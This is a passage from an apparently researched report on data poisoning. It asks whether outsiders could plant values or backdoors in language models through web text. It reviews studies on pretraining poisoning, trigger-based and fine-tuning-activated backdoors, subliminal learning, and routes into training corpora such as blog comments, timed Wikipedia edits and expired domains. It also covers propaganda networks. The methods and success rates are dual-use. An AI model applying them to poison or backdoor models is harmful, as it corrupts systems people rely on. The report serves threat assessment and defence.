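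The advertising failed when Phi-2 was later fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with ordinary answers. The model then used the word in only 0.6% of its answers. Gloaguen and colleagues explain that Alpaca's ordinary answers directly conflict with the advertising. The attacker's choice of Alpaca for the simulated fine-tuning may also have contributed, because in a separate comparison the attack always did worst on whichever dataset the attacker had simulated. But the attack on the safeguards still worked after fine-tuning on Alpaca, at rates above 50%, so the conflict probably explains at least part of the failure.

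FAB also depended heavily on how the user trained the model. On medical questions, an altered Llama model advertised in 44% of answers after standard fine-tuning. The rate was 9% with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and 0.4% with a simpler rule for updating the weights. The experiments covered only models of up to 3 billion parameters. The behaviour usually appeared within a few hundred training steps, so users who retest a model after fine-tuning have a good chance of noticing it.

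*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, classes FAB as a backdoor whose trigger is the fine-tuning itself. FAB is not a backdoor by the definition used here, because after fine-tuning the behaviour needs no special input. Inserting one word into answers is not a value either. FAB shows that harmless data can release behaviour that a model did not show before, which a sceptic about dormant values might have doubted. It doesn't show that documents can plant such behaviour, because both terms in the formula require the attacker to hold the weights and adjust them step by step, which a person who publishes articles cannot do.

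Some attacks need both fine-tuning and a trigger. In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues altered an image classifier so that a faint pattern added to a picture would make it choose the wrong label, but only after someone had fine-tuned the classifier. Across five datasets, the pattern worked less than 1% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 99% of the time after. Here too, the attacker supplies the model's weights.

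### Harmless facts that suggest a character

The attack that Betley and colleagues describe in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025) is closer to a planted value because it works through the meaning of the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on questions asking for the name of a bird, and the answers were 208 now-obsolete names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). As Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) recount in *Homeopathic Learning*, GPT-4.1 then took on a broad 19th-century persona, though the effect was much weaker in open models.

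The toy model from the previous section gives a plausible explanation. An obsolete bird name is far more probable from a 19th-century writer than from a modern assistant, so each example is evidence for that character, who has many other traits as well. No single answer is harmful or even strange. Betley and colleagues also produced what they call inductive backdoors. Banerjee and Aarne describe these as backdoors in which neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour has to appear in the training data, because the model arrives at both by generalizing.

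These experiments support half of the mechanism behind a planted value by showing that narrow, harmless fine-tuning data can bring out a broad character the model has already learned about. But in the experiments, the attacker wrote the fine-tuning data, and the model had learned about the 19th century from its pretraining corpus. Orrinvale's supporters could write only the text that describes the character, not the fine-tuning data that would bring it out.

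### Clean data that creates a backdoor

Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data rather than weaken it. They told a model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but they could still pass the habit to another copy of the same model, an effect known as subliminal learning. A copy fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

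The same pattern appeared with the old bird names and in two other settings. The percentages below are for inputs that contain the trigger.

| Poisoned examples | Behaviour measured | Poisoned examples alone | Mixed with clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists for Michael | Replies in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Obsolete bird names for Michael | 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Cheating on tasks, under a prompt that asks for it | Misaligned answers to other questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
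| Handwritten digits with a white patch, labelled "7" | Other patched digits read as "7" | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Longer training doesn't explain the result for German. When the team trained a model on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as it used for the largest mixture, the model still never replied in German. The persona figures are less exact, because the model that scored the answers was lenient.

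Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a statistical method that fits data while penalizing large coefficients. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael), so either could explain the German. The task makes up much more of the input than the name does, so the penalty favours attributing the German to the task. Ordinary conversations contain no number lists, so the model answers them in English. Adding clean examples, which contain the same task without the German, rules out the task as the explanation and leaves only the name.

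In the regression, the share of the trait that appears in an ordinary conversation with the trigger is:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here *n<sub>p</sub>* and *n<sub>c</sub>* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* are the penalties for attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger, with *a* much smaller than *c*. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *L* is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises *L* to 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated (*q* = 0), *L* stays at about 0.03 no matter how many are added.

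The experimental results mostly fit the regression. The German replies disappeared when the team replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, and in all nine settings where the team removed the names from the prompts. But the regression doesn't explain why one model learned to reply in German from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. Its constants were also chosen for illustration, so the close match with the observed 72% is weak evidence for it.

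The result is a backdoor by the definition above. It needs a trigger in the poisoned examples and clean examples of nearly the same task in the same training run. Articles about Orrinvale have no such trigger and don't resemble shopping conversations, and the team did not test pretraining. The finding therefore gives little reason to think that ordinary fine-tuning would strengthen a planted value. But it shows that a developer can't establish that a suspicious batch of data is safe by training a model on that batch alone and finding nothing wrong.

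The difference may also matter when a developer tries to correct a planted value. Contrasting examples narrowed the loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's experiment, and Betley and colleagues saw something similar. The persona they trained with 90 poisoned examples appeared with or without the trigger, but when they added 3,000 harmless examples, it appeared only with the trigger. Suppose a developer notices a preference for Orrinvale and adds shopping conversations in which the assistant is neutral. The model might learn to be neutral when people are shopping and keep its preference elsewhere, which would be closer to a backdoor than the original value was. No experiment has tested this with values planted through documents, but a developer who makes such a correction should check subjects it didn't cover.

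### A proposal to seed the web

In *Stealth Pretraining Seeding(SPS) for planting Logic Landmines During LLM Training*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that sounds much like Orrinvale's. The attacker scatters small, harmless-looking pieces of text across many websites. Crawlers collect the text, and training on it gradually changes how a model represents some concept. The attack, which the team calls PermaFrost, stays hidden until a precise trigger activates it.

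Kumar and colleagues tested something much simpler because they considered poisoning at pretraining scale infeasible to study. They fine-tuned six finished models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on pairs of examples. Each pair showed the model refusing a harmful request, then complying with the same request with a marker string added. These examples showed the behavior directly, so the models did not have to infer it from scattered web text.

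Even this direct method produced weak backdoors. The models refused without the marker and complied when it was present, as intended, on only 12 to 24% of test prompts, depending on the model. They did the reverse on 15 to 27%. The reverse pattern was more common in three of the six models, so adding the marker made those models comply less often. The models also complied with roughly half of the prompts when the marker was absent, so the harmful behaviour was hardly dormant.

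Most of the paper measures how a model's predictions change from layer to layer, with and without the marker. Those measurements may help people detect backdoors, but they are not evidence that scattered text could install one, and they are irrelevant to values that need no trigger.

### Pretraining text as preparation

One argument in discussions of secret loyalties is that planted text alone probably couldn't make a model work covertly for someone, because knowing a great deal about loyal agents doesn't make a model loyal. Banerjee and Aarne have a similar doubt because they think a sophisticated loyalty may require precise changes to a model's behaviour, and someone who poisons pretraining data can't control which documents survive filtering or what effect they have.

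An attacker might still use the text as preparation. From it, the model could learn who the beneficiary is, what would serve that person's interests and how a loyal agent tends to behave. Someone who later tampered with the post-training data might then need fewer and less conspicuous examples, and a reviewer who saw the data from only one stage would have less reason for suspicion. Developers often build safety classifiers from the same base models, so the text might also affect the systems meant to catch the attack.

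No experiment has tested this argument. A test could apply the same post-training attack to two models, only one of which had trained on the preparatory text, and compare how many poisoned examples the attack needed on each and how many of those a filter caught. Related results are mixed. Descriptions of the Axolotl chatbot made its behaviour easier for GPT-4o to learn, but Jose and Stastny's documents in praise of reward hacking backfired.

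The attacker would also need access to post-training. Banerjee and Aarne expect that this would usually require an insider, because most post-training data comes from private sources. However, some datasets are public, and some developers train on users' feedback. An insider could also skip the preparation and install a backdoor directly, as Hubinger and colleagues did. Preparing the model would be worthwhile only if it made the second step much harder to notice.

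A two-stage attack is a different threat from a planted value that benign fine-tuning brings out. A two-stage attacker writes some of the later data and can make it fit the earlier text. Orrinvale's supporters can't do this, so their attack is less likely to work. Careful control over who contributes to post-training data could stop a two-stage attack at its second step, but it would not stop a value that benign data brings out, because the post-training data would contain nothing wrong.

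## How outside text gets into a training corpus

Anyone can publish a web page, but most pages are never used to train a model. Olmo 3's developers kept only about 4% of the web documents they started with, though many of the discarded ones were duplicates. Orrinvale's supporters should expect most of their articles to be discarded too. The access premise depends on how many are kept, and on whether an outsider can make an article more likely to be kept.

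### Expired domains and timed edits

Early data-poisoning researchers mostly assumed that an attacker could alter the training data, then measured the damage. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an attacker would get that access and gave the first practical demonstration of it.

One of the two attacks Carlini and colleagues describe relies on expired domain names. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the content separately. If a site's owner stops paying for its domain name, someone else can buy it and put new content at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images. They bought some expired domains, served only error messages from them, and over six months counted more than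 800 dataset downloads they could have poisoned. They searched for signs that anyone had used the method before and found none. To estimate the harm, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M for each error they wanted to cause. A model trained on that copy made the intended error for 60% of the images they targeted.

This attack matters less for language models. The ten datasets in the main analysis all linked to images, whereas Common Crawl saves a copy of each page it visits, and someone who buys the domain later can't change that copy.

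The other attack targets text from Wikipedia, which releases regular snapshots of all its articles. Developers train on these snapshots instead of the live site. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but if a snapshot captures a bad edit first, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently. The snapshots follow a predictable schedule, so an attacker can time an edit to land just before an article is captured. Carlini and colleagues used records of past edits, without making any of their own, to estimate that an attacker could get changes into 6.5% of English articles. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%. They expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

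### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a route to a much larger part of the web, the comments that visitors leave on pages they don't own. The team estimated the chance that a comment aimed at a randomly chosen page would end up in a training corpus:

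$$P(\text{included}) = \underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{text extracted}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page kept}} \approx 0.0013$$

The first figure, 3.4%, is the share of 181,857 pages in a recent Common Crawl release that had comments. For the second, the team replaced real comments with its own in saved copies of such pages, then extracted the plain text with the program Olmo 3's developers use. The new comments survived 71.9% of the time. The third figure combines the pass rates of three filters from the same developers. Simple rules about length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, language filters kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%.

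That percentage counts the 96.6% of pages without comments as failures, but an attacker would skip them. On pages with comments, the estimate implies that about 4% of comments would reach the corpus. To get 250 documents in, a number that matters in backdoor research, an attacker choosing pages at random would have to try about 190,000, of which only about 6,000 would have comments.

In other ways the estimate overstates what an attacker could do. Not every page with comments accepts new ones from strangers. In a separate count, the team found that fewer than a quarter of pages with comments had a form that people could use without an account. Counting only those pages would reduce the estimate from 0.13% to about 0.03%. The estimate also doesn't account for moderators and spam filters, because Graf and colleagues never posted on a real website, to avoid harming anyone. They did confirm that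 comments posted to a private test site appeared in the extracted text.

A 0.13% share of Common Crawl's documents would outnumber all of Wikipedia's documents in Dolma 3, but an attacker would have to comment on every page that has comments to reach that share.

Writing better comments would do little to help an attacker get them past the filters. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had passed, and the survival rate did not improve significantly. This is probably because the filters score whole pages, and a comment is usually a small part of its page.

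An advertiser can reach many sites without asking each owner, but the team found no text advertisements in the more than one million advertising slots it examined in Common Crawl. Common Crawl saves pages without running their scripts, and 92.9% of the slots were empty placeholders that a script would have filled. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the slots were filled. About three quarters of them held the advertisement in a separate frame that the surrounding page can't read. Another 5.6% contained ordinary text, but it was all topic suggestions generated by Google or stray code rather than text from advertisers.

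### What survives rewriting

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages before training, as the K2 Team did for part of K2-Horizon's data. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects planted text by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase about 300 documents for each of four kinds of attack. Random characters and word-for-word repetitions, which other researchers have used to make models malfunction, survived in about 1% of documents. A trigger string for a backdoor survived in 6.7%, but claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

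Rewriting is therefore a much better defence against backdoors with a fixed trigger than against planted values, which depend on meaning rather than exact wording. However, the experiment used bare claims, whereas an explanatory document also gives reasons and connects them to what an AI is like. A paraphrase could keep the claim but lose that connection. The paraphrased text also no longer matches anything an investigator could find on the web.

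### What the comments did to models

Graf and colleagues also trained models on this kind of text. They wrote 60 short exchanges for each of three pairs of rivals (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna), all favouring the same company in the pair for various reasons. They mixed 40 exchanges from each set into the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on ordinary chat and safety data. On the remaining 20, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the favourable answer and to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

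Some of the planted exchanges labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", which a filter could easily spot. Others were plain text without labels. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to the score when it made up 0.1% of training tokens.

| Model size (parameters) | Labelled, before fine-tuning | Labelled, after | Plain text, before fine-tuning | Plain text, after |
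|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | +17.7 | +9.0 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | +19.4 | +7.7 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | +19.6 | +2.0 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | +17.4 | +0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | +18.2 | −0.3 |

Before fine-tuning, the planted text shifted every model by nearly 20 points. Fine-tuning removed most of the shift, and more of it in larger models. In the largest model, 2.6 points remained with labels and none without them. With only 20 test exchanges per pair of companies, a difference of two or three points could be noise. Even the largest of these models is tiny by commercial standards, so nobody knows whether the trend continues in larger ones.

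A poison rate of 0.1% of tokens is also much higher than comments could plausibly reach. The team's comments averaged 37.5 words, so if a typical page had 750 words, placing a comment in 0.13% of all documents would contribute only about 0.007% of the words. The lower rates in the experiment are more realistic. At 0.001% of tokens, labelled exchanges shifted the largest model by 11.2 points before fine-tuning and 2.3 points after it. Cutting the planted text a hundredfold had less effect than fine-tuning.

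These results are discouraging for an attacker who wants a lasting preference, but they don't test a planted value as this report defines it. The planted text said that Citroën was better than Renault, not that a good AI assistant prefers Citroën. The test questions were about the same two companies, so they couldn't show whether the preference spread to other subjects. The fine-tuning data also did nothing in particular to elicit the preference, whereas the Orrinvale case depends on later conversations that fit the planted value.

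### Propaganda in the corpus

The strongest evidence that outside text reaches commercial models comes from propaganda whose authors probably weren't thinking about AI. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the government had scripted or selected. They then searched for long matching passages in CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl. More than 3.1 million documents matched. These made up 1.64% of the corpus's Chinese documents and were about 41 times as numerous as those from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched reached 24%.

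Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread elsewhere, so a developer who blocked the official sources would still collect most of the text. Similarly, *SWARM* (2026), a study of Russian propaganda in search results, found that a blocklist of known propaganda outlets missed most of the documents that supported Russian narratives, because mainstream sites carried such material too.

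Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open model, on the scripted articles, then gave it standard post-training in English. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Unscripted articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect. The experiment separates the effect of training from that of web search, and the training effect persisted after post-training. But the model was probably easier to influence because it saw the articles at the end of pretraining and had seen little Chinese text before them.

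The evidence about commercial models is less direct. Several completed a phrase typical of the scripted articles correctly 3 to 10% of the time when given its first half, so they had probably trained on such text. Waight and colleagues report on their companion website that human raters in a blind comparison found commercial models' Chinese answers more favourable to China than their English answers 75.3% of the time. Text by ordinary Chinese writers could explain part of that gap. The team acknowledges that none of its six studies is decisive alone, but argues that state influence on training data best explains the combined results. It considers the influence so far unintentional.

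This is good evidence that outsiders can get text into a training corpus, at least when the outsider is a government with newspapers, apps and years of output. Such a government can also suppress opposing text, which an appliance company's supporters can't do. Getting text into later stages of training is harder because less of that data comes from the open web.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network may be a deliberate attempt to get text into training data, which Chinese state media seems to have done by accident. The network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model whose developers filter out the network's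 sites. The apparent aim was to reach models rather than human readers, a tactic researchers call "LLM grooming".

In March 2025, the misinformation tracker NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticized the report for not publishing its full set of questions and for counting some answers that had flagged the claims as disinformation. They put 13 prompts about such claims to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claims, and 8% cited one of the network's sites, mostly without endorsing the claims.

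Nearly all the citations came in response to narrow questions about details that only the network had covered. Alyukov and colleagues attribute them to "data voids", topics on which a search finds little reliable information, and conclude there is little evidence of grooming.

Their data supports a narrower conclusion because they used the chatbots' ordinary web interfaces, where the chatbots could search the web. A citation therefore shows what a search found that day, not what the model learned in training, and a model that had learned a claim might repeat it without citing anyone. The low rate of false answers suggests that any training effect on these claims was small in early 2025. Measuring that effect properly would require asking the same questions with search turned off, preferably of models trained before and after the network began publishing at scale.

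Audits of open models can avoid the problem of web search, but identifying a cause is hard. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared four open models fine-tuned from the same base model for different language communities. When the questions were in Russian, the model for Ukrainian speakers was the least resistant to Russian wartime narratives. The study attributes such differences to the makeup of the training data, the languages it covers and the form of the question, but doesn't trace them to any particular set of websites.

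### Sabotage

Other groups want to damage models rather than persuade them. Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, offers website owners links that they can hide in their pages to lead AI companies' crawlers to computer code with logic errors (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). On its website, the project calls AI a threat to humanity and says, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Landymore reports no effect on any model and says AI companies may be able to filter the data out.

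A Reddit group with 46,000 followers takes a less technical approach and posts absurd stories for AI systems to pick up. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes the group's best-known success, when DuckDuckGo's AI summary briefly showed users the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The speed of such successes suggests that AI systems find the stories through web search rather than learning them in training. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who published a made-up ranking of tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. Although the post's title refers to training data, a developer could hardly have collected the page, trained a model on it and released the model in a day.

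Correcting or removing the page it drew on can fix a false search summary, and the one about Trump appears to be gone. But what a model learned in pretraining stays in its weights until a developer trains it away or replaces the model.

### Advocacy and hopeful fiction

Some people write for models because they want AI to behave better. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested whether synthetic documents could make a model more compassionate towards animals. The documents linked being a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant with concern for other species. Their organisation, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, is not a model developer. Both facts make the study unusually close to the Orrinvale case, though the value it tested is kinder.

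The pair trained Llama 3.1 8B on a few thousand such documents and tested it on 26 questions about situations involving animals, with another model scoring the answers. The document-trained model scored 77%, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions and compassionate answers. The comparison favoured the documents because they supplied about 5.1 million tokens, while the answers supplied only 0.19 million. The document-trained model also became more compassionate towards people, who did not feature in the documents.

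Brazilek and Tidmarsh report in their abstract that the advantage was gone after fine-tuning on about 5,000 unrelated instructions, but in their list of contributions they write that the gains "survive subsequent conventional fine-tuning". The abstract's claim is more cautious and is the safer basis for judging the threat. Commercial post-training uses far more than 5,000 examples, although developers would also use more documents. The researchers trained their own copies of an open model, so the study offers no evidence that their documents have affected a deployed model.

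The Hyperstition project produces stories in which AI treats people well, in the hope that future models will learn to expect this of themselves. A "hyperstition" is an idea that helps make itself true by circulating. The best support for the approach comes from Anthropic's blackmail tests, where similar stories helped, but Anthropic controlled the training. No comparable evidence links the Hyperstition stories to the behaviour of a deployed model.

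### When writing for models is an attack

The earlier definition of data poisoning depends on what the developer intended. Taken literally, it covers even an essay whose author hopes that future models will read it and be kinder to animals. It also covers much marketing. Companies already try to get chatbots to mention their products, and Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that this is functionally similar to what the poisoning groups do. In his view, what to call it depends on one's perspective.

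Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026) compares poisoning with bus boycotts and with the sabotage of machinery by workers during labour disputes. The comparison fits Poison Fountain better than it fits an attempt to plant a value, because protesters usually want their opponents to know about the protest, whereas a planted value is likely to last only if the developer doesn't notice it.

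A more useful test is whether the developer could tell who wrote the text and why, and so decide whether to train on it. If Orrinvale published an article under its own name arguing that AI assistants should recommend its appliances, that would be advertising. Spreading the same argument across thousands of pages under invented names would hide its source and purpose from the developer. Brazilek and Tidmarsh pass the test because they released their documents openly under their own names. Poison Fountain fails because, although it announces its aims publicly, it asks website owners to hide its links.

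The test is a way to judge the writer's conduct, but developers can't rely on it to protect a model. Other sites copy text without its byline, and rewriting removes any remaining signs of where the text came from. An honest article can therefore look the same as a disguised one by the time it reaches the corpus, and the model could learn the same preference from either.

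## How much planted text it would take

Even if some of Orrinvale's articles get into a training corpus, they will be a few pages among billions. How much that matters depends on whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the training text or a fixed number of documents. A share of 0.1% would mean 10 billion tokens in a corpus of 10 trillion, far more than a company's supporters could write. But if a few hundred articles were enough regardless of the corpus's size, one busy blog could hold them all.

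### Counting documents instead of percentages

Researchers first measured poison as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from a simulated attacker. They then turned the models into chatbots with clean fine-tuning and preference training. The study covered four attacks and was the first to test whether poisoned pretraining text could affect a finished chatbot.

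| What the attacker wanted | Trigger needed | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish instead of an answer | Yes | Yes, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating a private prompt | Yes | Yes, more strongly in larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable effect |
| Favouring one product, or a false fact, over another | No | Yes, a consistent bias |

The attack on beliefs is the closest to a planted value because it has no trigger. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, and wrote conversations in which the assistant always favoured the same side of a pair. After post-training, the models still favoured that side on questions they had not seen. But the attacker had about 100 million tokens for 100 comparisons, or roughly a million for each. The team tried lower poison rates only for the gibberish attack, which still worked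 at 0.001%, so how little text it would take to shift a preference remained unknown.

A year later, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the poisoned share of the training data was the wrong measure for at least some backdoors. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and most were proportional to the model's size. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set at random positions.

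The team planted a very simple behaviour in which the model was to produce gibberish when a trigger string appeared in the input and write normally otherwise. They measured success by how much perplexity rose after the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable, and an increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

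Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The attack was no weaker on the larger model, even though the poison's share was more than 20 times smaller. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which could offset the extra clean text.

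A second backdoor made a model switch from English to German. The researchers installed it by resuming the pretraining of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to do the same thing, it took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to exceed an 80% success rate, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

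The 250 documents often cited as the number needed to poison a language model made models of these sizes produce gibberish when tested before any post-training. The German backdoor nearly disappeared from the 6.9-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning on up to 2,000 examples that taught it to answer German questions in English. Souly and colleagues leave open whether pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training and whether more complex behaviours need more documents.

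### A more complicated behaviour

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* is relevant to both questions. It describes three models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each pretrained on 100 billion tokens and then trained as an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. This later training used only clean data and included supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent issue a harmful command.

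The team tested two kinds of trigger: a rare string that an attacker would have to place in the agent's input, and ordinary text that a user's request might contain. The table gives success rates at a poison rate of 0.1% of tokens, averaged over three training runs.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger, one attempt | Rare trigger, any of 32 attempts | Rare trigger, one attempt |
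|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The most striking figure, 92.7%, is the share of prompts for which the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. That is a reasonable measure for an attacker who needs to break into a computer only once. The single-attempt figure of 50.9% is a better guide for a planted preference, since a bias has little effect unless it appears in ordinary answers.

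Success rose with model size even though every model was trained on the same amount of poison. It also varied widely between runs, from 24% to 84% across the three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger. An outsider planting text couldn't rely on the average across runs, because the result would depend on the developer's particular training run.

The finding most relevant to planted values is that, in the largest model, poisoned documents worked much better as ordinary prose than as conversations. Some of the documents showed the behaviour in made-up conversations, as in earlier work, while others, such as technical notes, stated in prose that the trigger calls for the command. With the ordinary trigger, prose reached 92.7% and conversations reached 3.2%. The team's explanation is that clean post-training replaces a habit of responding in a certain way but doesn't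 correct what the model believes to be a fact. Explanatory documents are also declarations in prose, so this result makes the Orrinvale attack more plausible than the earlier experiments with conversations did. However, the declarations in this experiment prescribed one fixed command, and the team leaves open whether behaviour that can't be reduced to a memorised string would last as well.

The earlier figure of 250 documents did not hold for these agents. The team ran five smaller tests with 250 documents, across all three model sizes and both triggers, and the finished agents never issued the command. With 2,500 documents, the success rate over 32 attempts stayed below 2%. The full poison rate of 0.1% equals roughly half a million documents.

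In between, the results are erratic. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, success over 32 attempts was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the larger models also trained on more clean text, so these runs can't establish how the required number of documents changes with scale. They also don't show that the command was harder to learn than gibberish, because the team measured success after post-training and Souly and colleagues measured it before. An attacker who relied on the figure of 250 documents would still have failed here.

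### Preferences without a trigger

Graf and colleagues' experiment with pairs of rival companies, described in the previous section, offers some evidence on whether a fixed number of documents also determines the strength of a preference. They reported results by poison rate, but each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the rates convert to approximate numbers of planted tokens. The table pairs small models with larger ones that trained on a similar amount of planted text at a tenth of the rate. The figures are percentage points added to the score for the favoured company, for text with labelled speakers.

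| Planted tokens | Models compared (parameters) | Before fine-tuning, smaller / larger | After fine-tuning, smaller / larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.3 million | 65 million / 709 million | +9.5 / +11.1 | +5.5 / +1.5 |
| About 0.6 million | 150 million / 1.3 billion | +16.0 / +11.2 | +5.3 / +2.3 |
| About 3 million | 65 million / 709 million | +18.6 / +17.6 | +7.4 / +2.7 |
| About 6 million | 150 million / 1.3 billion | +20.1 / +18.7 | +5.6 / +3.3 |

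Before fine-tuning, similar amounts of planted text mostly produced similar shifts, even though the larger model had been trained on about ten times as much other text. So the pattern Souly and colleagues found may extend to simple preferences with no trigger. The pattern did not hold after fine-tuning, because the larger model kept less of the shift for every pair of companies. The small test set makes each figure imprecise, and the planted text for each pair was only 40 short exchanges, repeated hundreds of times in the larger models' training.

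The size trend after fine-tuning is the opposite of the one for the agents' harmful command. Several differences between the experiments could explain this, including the trigger, the much larger models in the agent study, and the form of the text. Graf and colleagues planted questions and answers rather than declarations in prose.

The ship-dispatching study by Baines and colleagues comes closest to testing how much text it takes to plant a value in the fuller sense. They varied the amount of midtraining text from 1 million to 1 billion tokens. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on 1, 5 or 50 million tokens had no effect on its choices. Larger models adopted the value, but adding more text strengthened it only slightly. Changing a small part of the fine-tuning data made a bigger difference than large changes in the amount of midtraining text.

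The lower end of that range gives an outsider little reason to expect that a small amount of planted text would work. Even a small dose made up half of what the model read at that stage, and most conditions had only one training run. None of these experiments tested how little text would be enough to give a model a value if it were scattered through a full pretraining corpus.

### Competing text

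Planting a value probably takes more text than planting a backdoor, because other people also write about the subjects a value concerns, and what they write can contradict the planted documents. A backdoor's rare trigger appears nowhere else in the corpus, so the poisoned documents are the model's only evidence about what follows it. Adding a trillion tokens of clean text would add no examples that contradict them.

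A simple calculation illustrates the difference. Let *p* be the number of planted documents and *r* the number of other documents that bear on the same question. The planted share of the relevant text is:

$$s = \frac{p}{p+r}$$

For a rare trigger, *r* is zero, so *s* is 100% however large the corpus grows. If the corpus contains 250 planted articles and 750 other pages about whether Orrinvale's appliances are any good, *s* is 25%. If doubling the corpus adds another 750 such pages but no planted articles, *s* falls to about 14%. On a subject with a million relevant pages, 250 planted articles would make *s* 0.025%.

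The formula treats every document as equally persuasive and every unplanted page as competing with the planted ones, which exaggerates the competition. A repair manual for an Orrinvale washing machine, for example, contains nothing about what an AI should recommend. But the formula helps to show why Orrinvale's obscurity is only a partial advantage for its supporters. Although there would be few other pages about the company, the supporters' articles also make a claim about how a good AI assistant behaves. The web contains a great deal of text on that subject, much of it describing assistants as impartial.

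Governments can achieve a large share *s* on subjects they care about, as with the 24% that Waight and colleagues found among Chinese documents mentioning certain leaders or institutions. Graf and colleagues point out that outsiders may find it easier to saturate the web in languages with less text online, so an attacker might have a better chance with a model trained mainly on such a language than with one trained mostly on English.

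### From tokens to comments and articles

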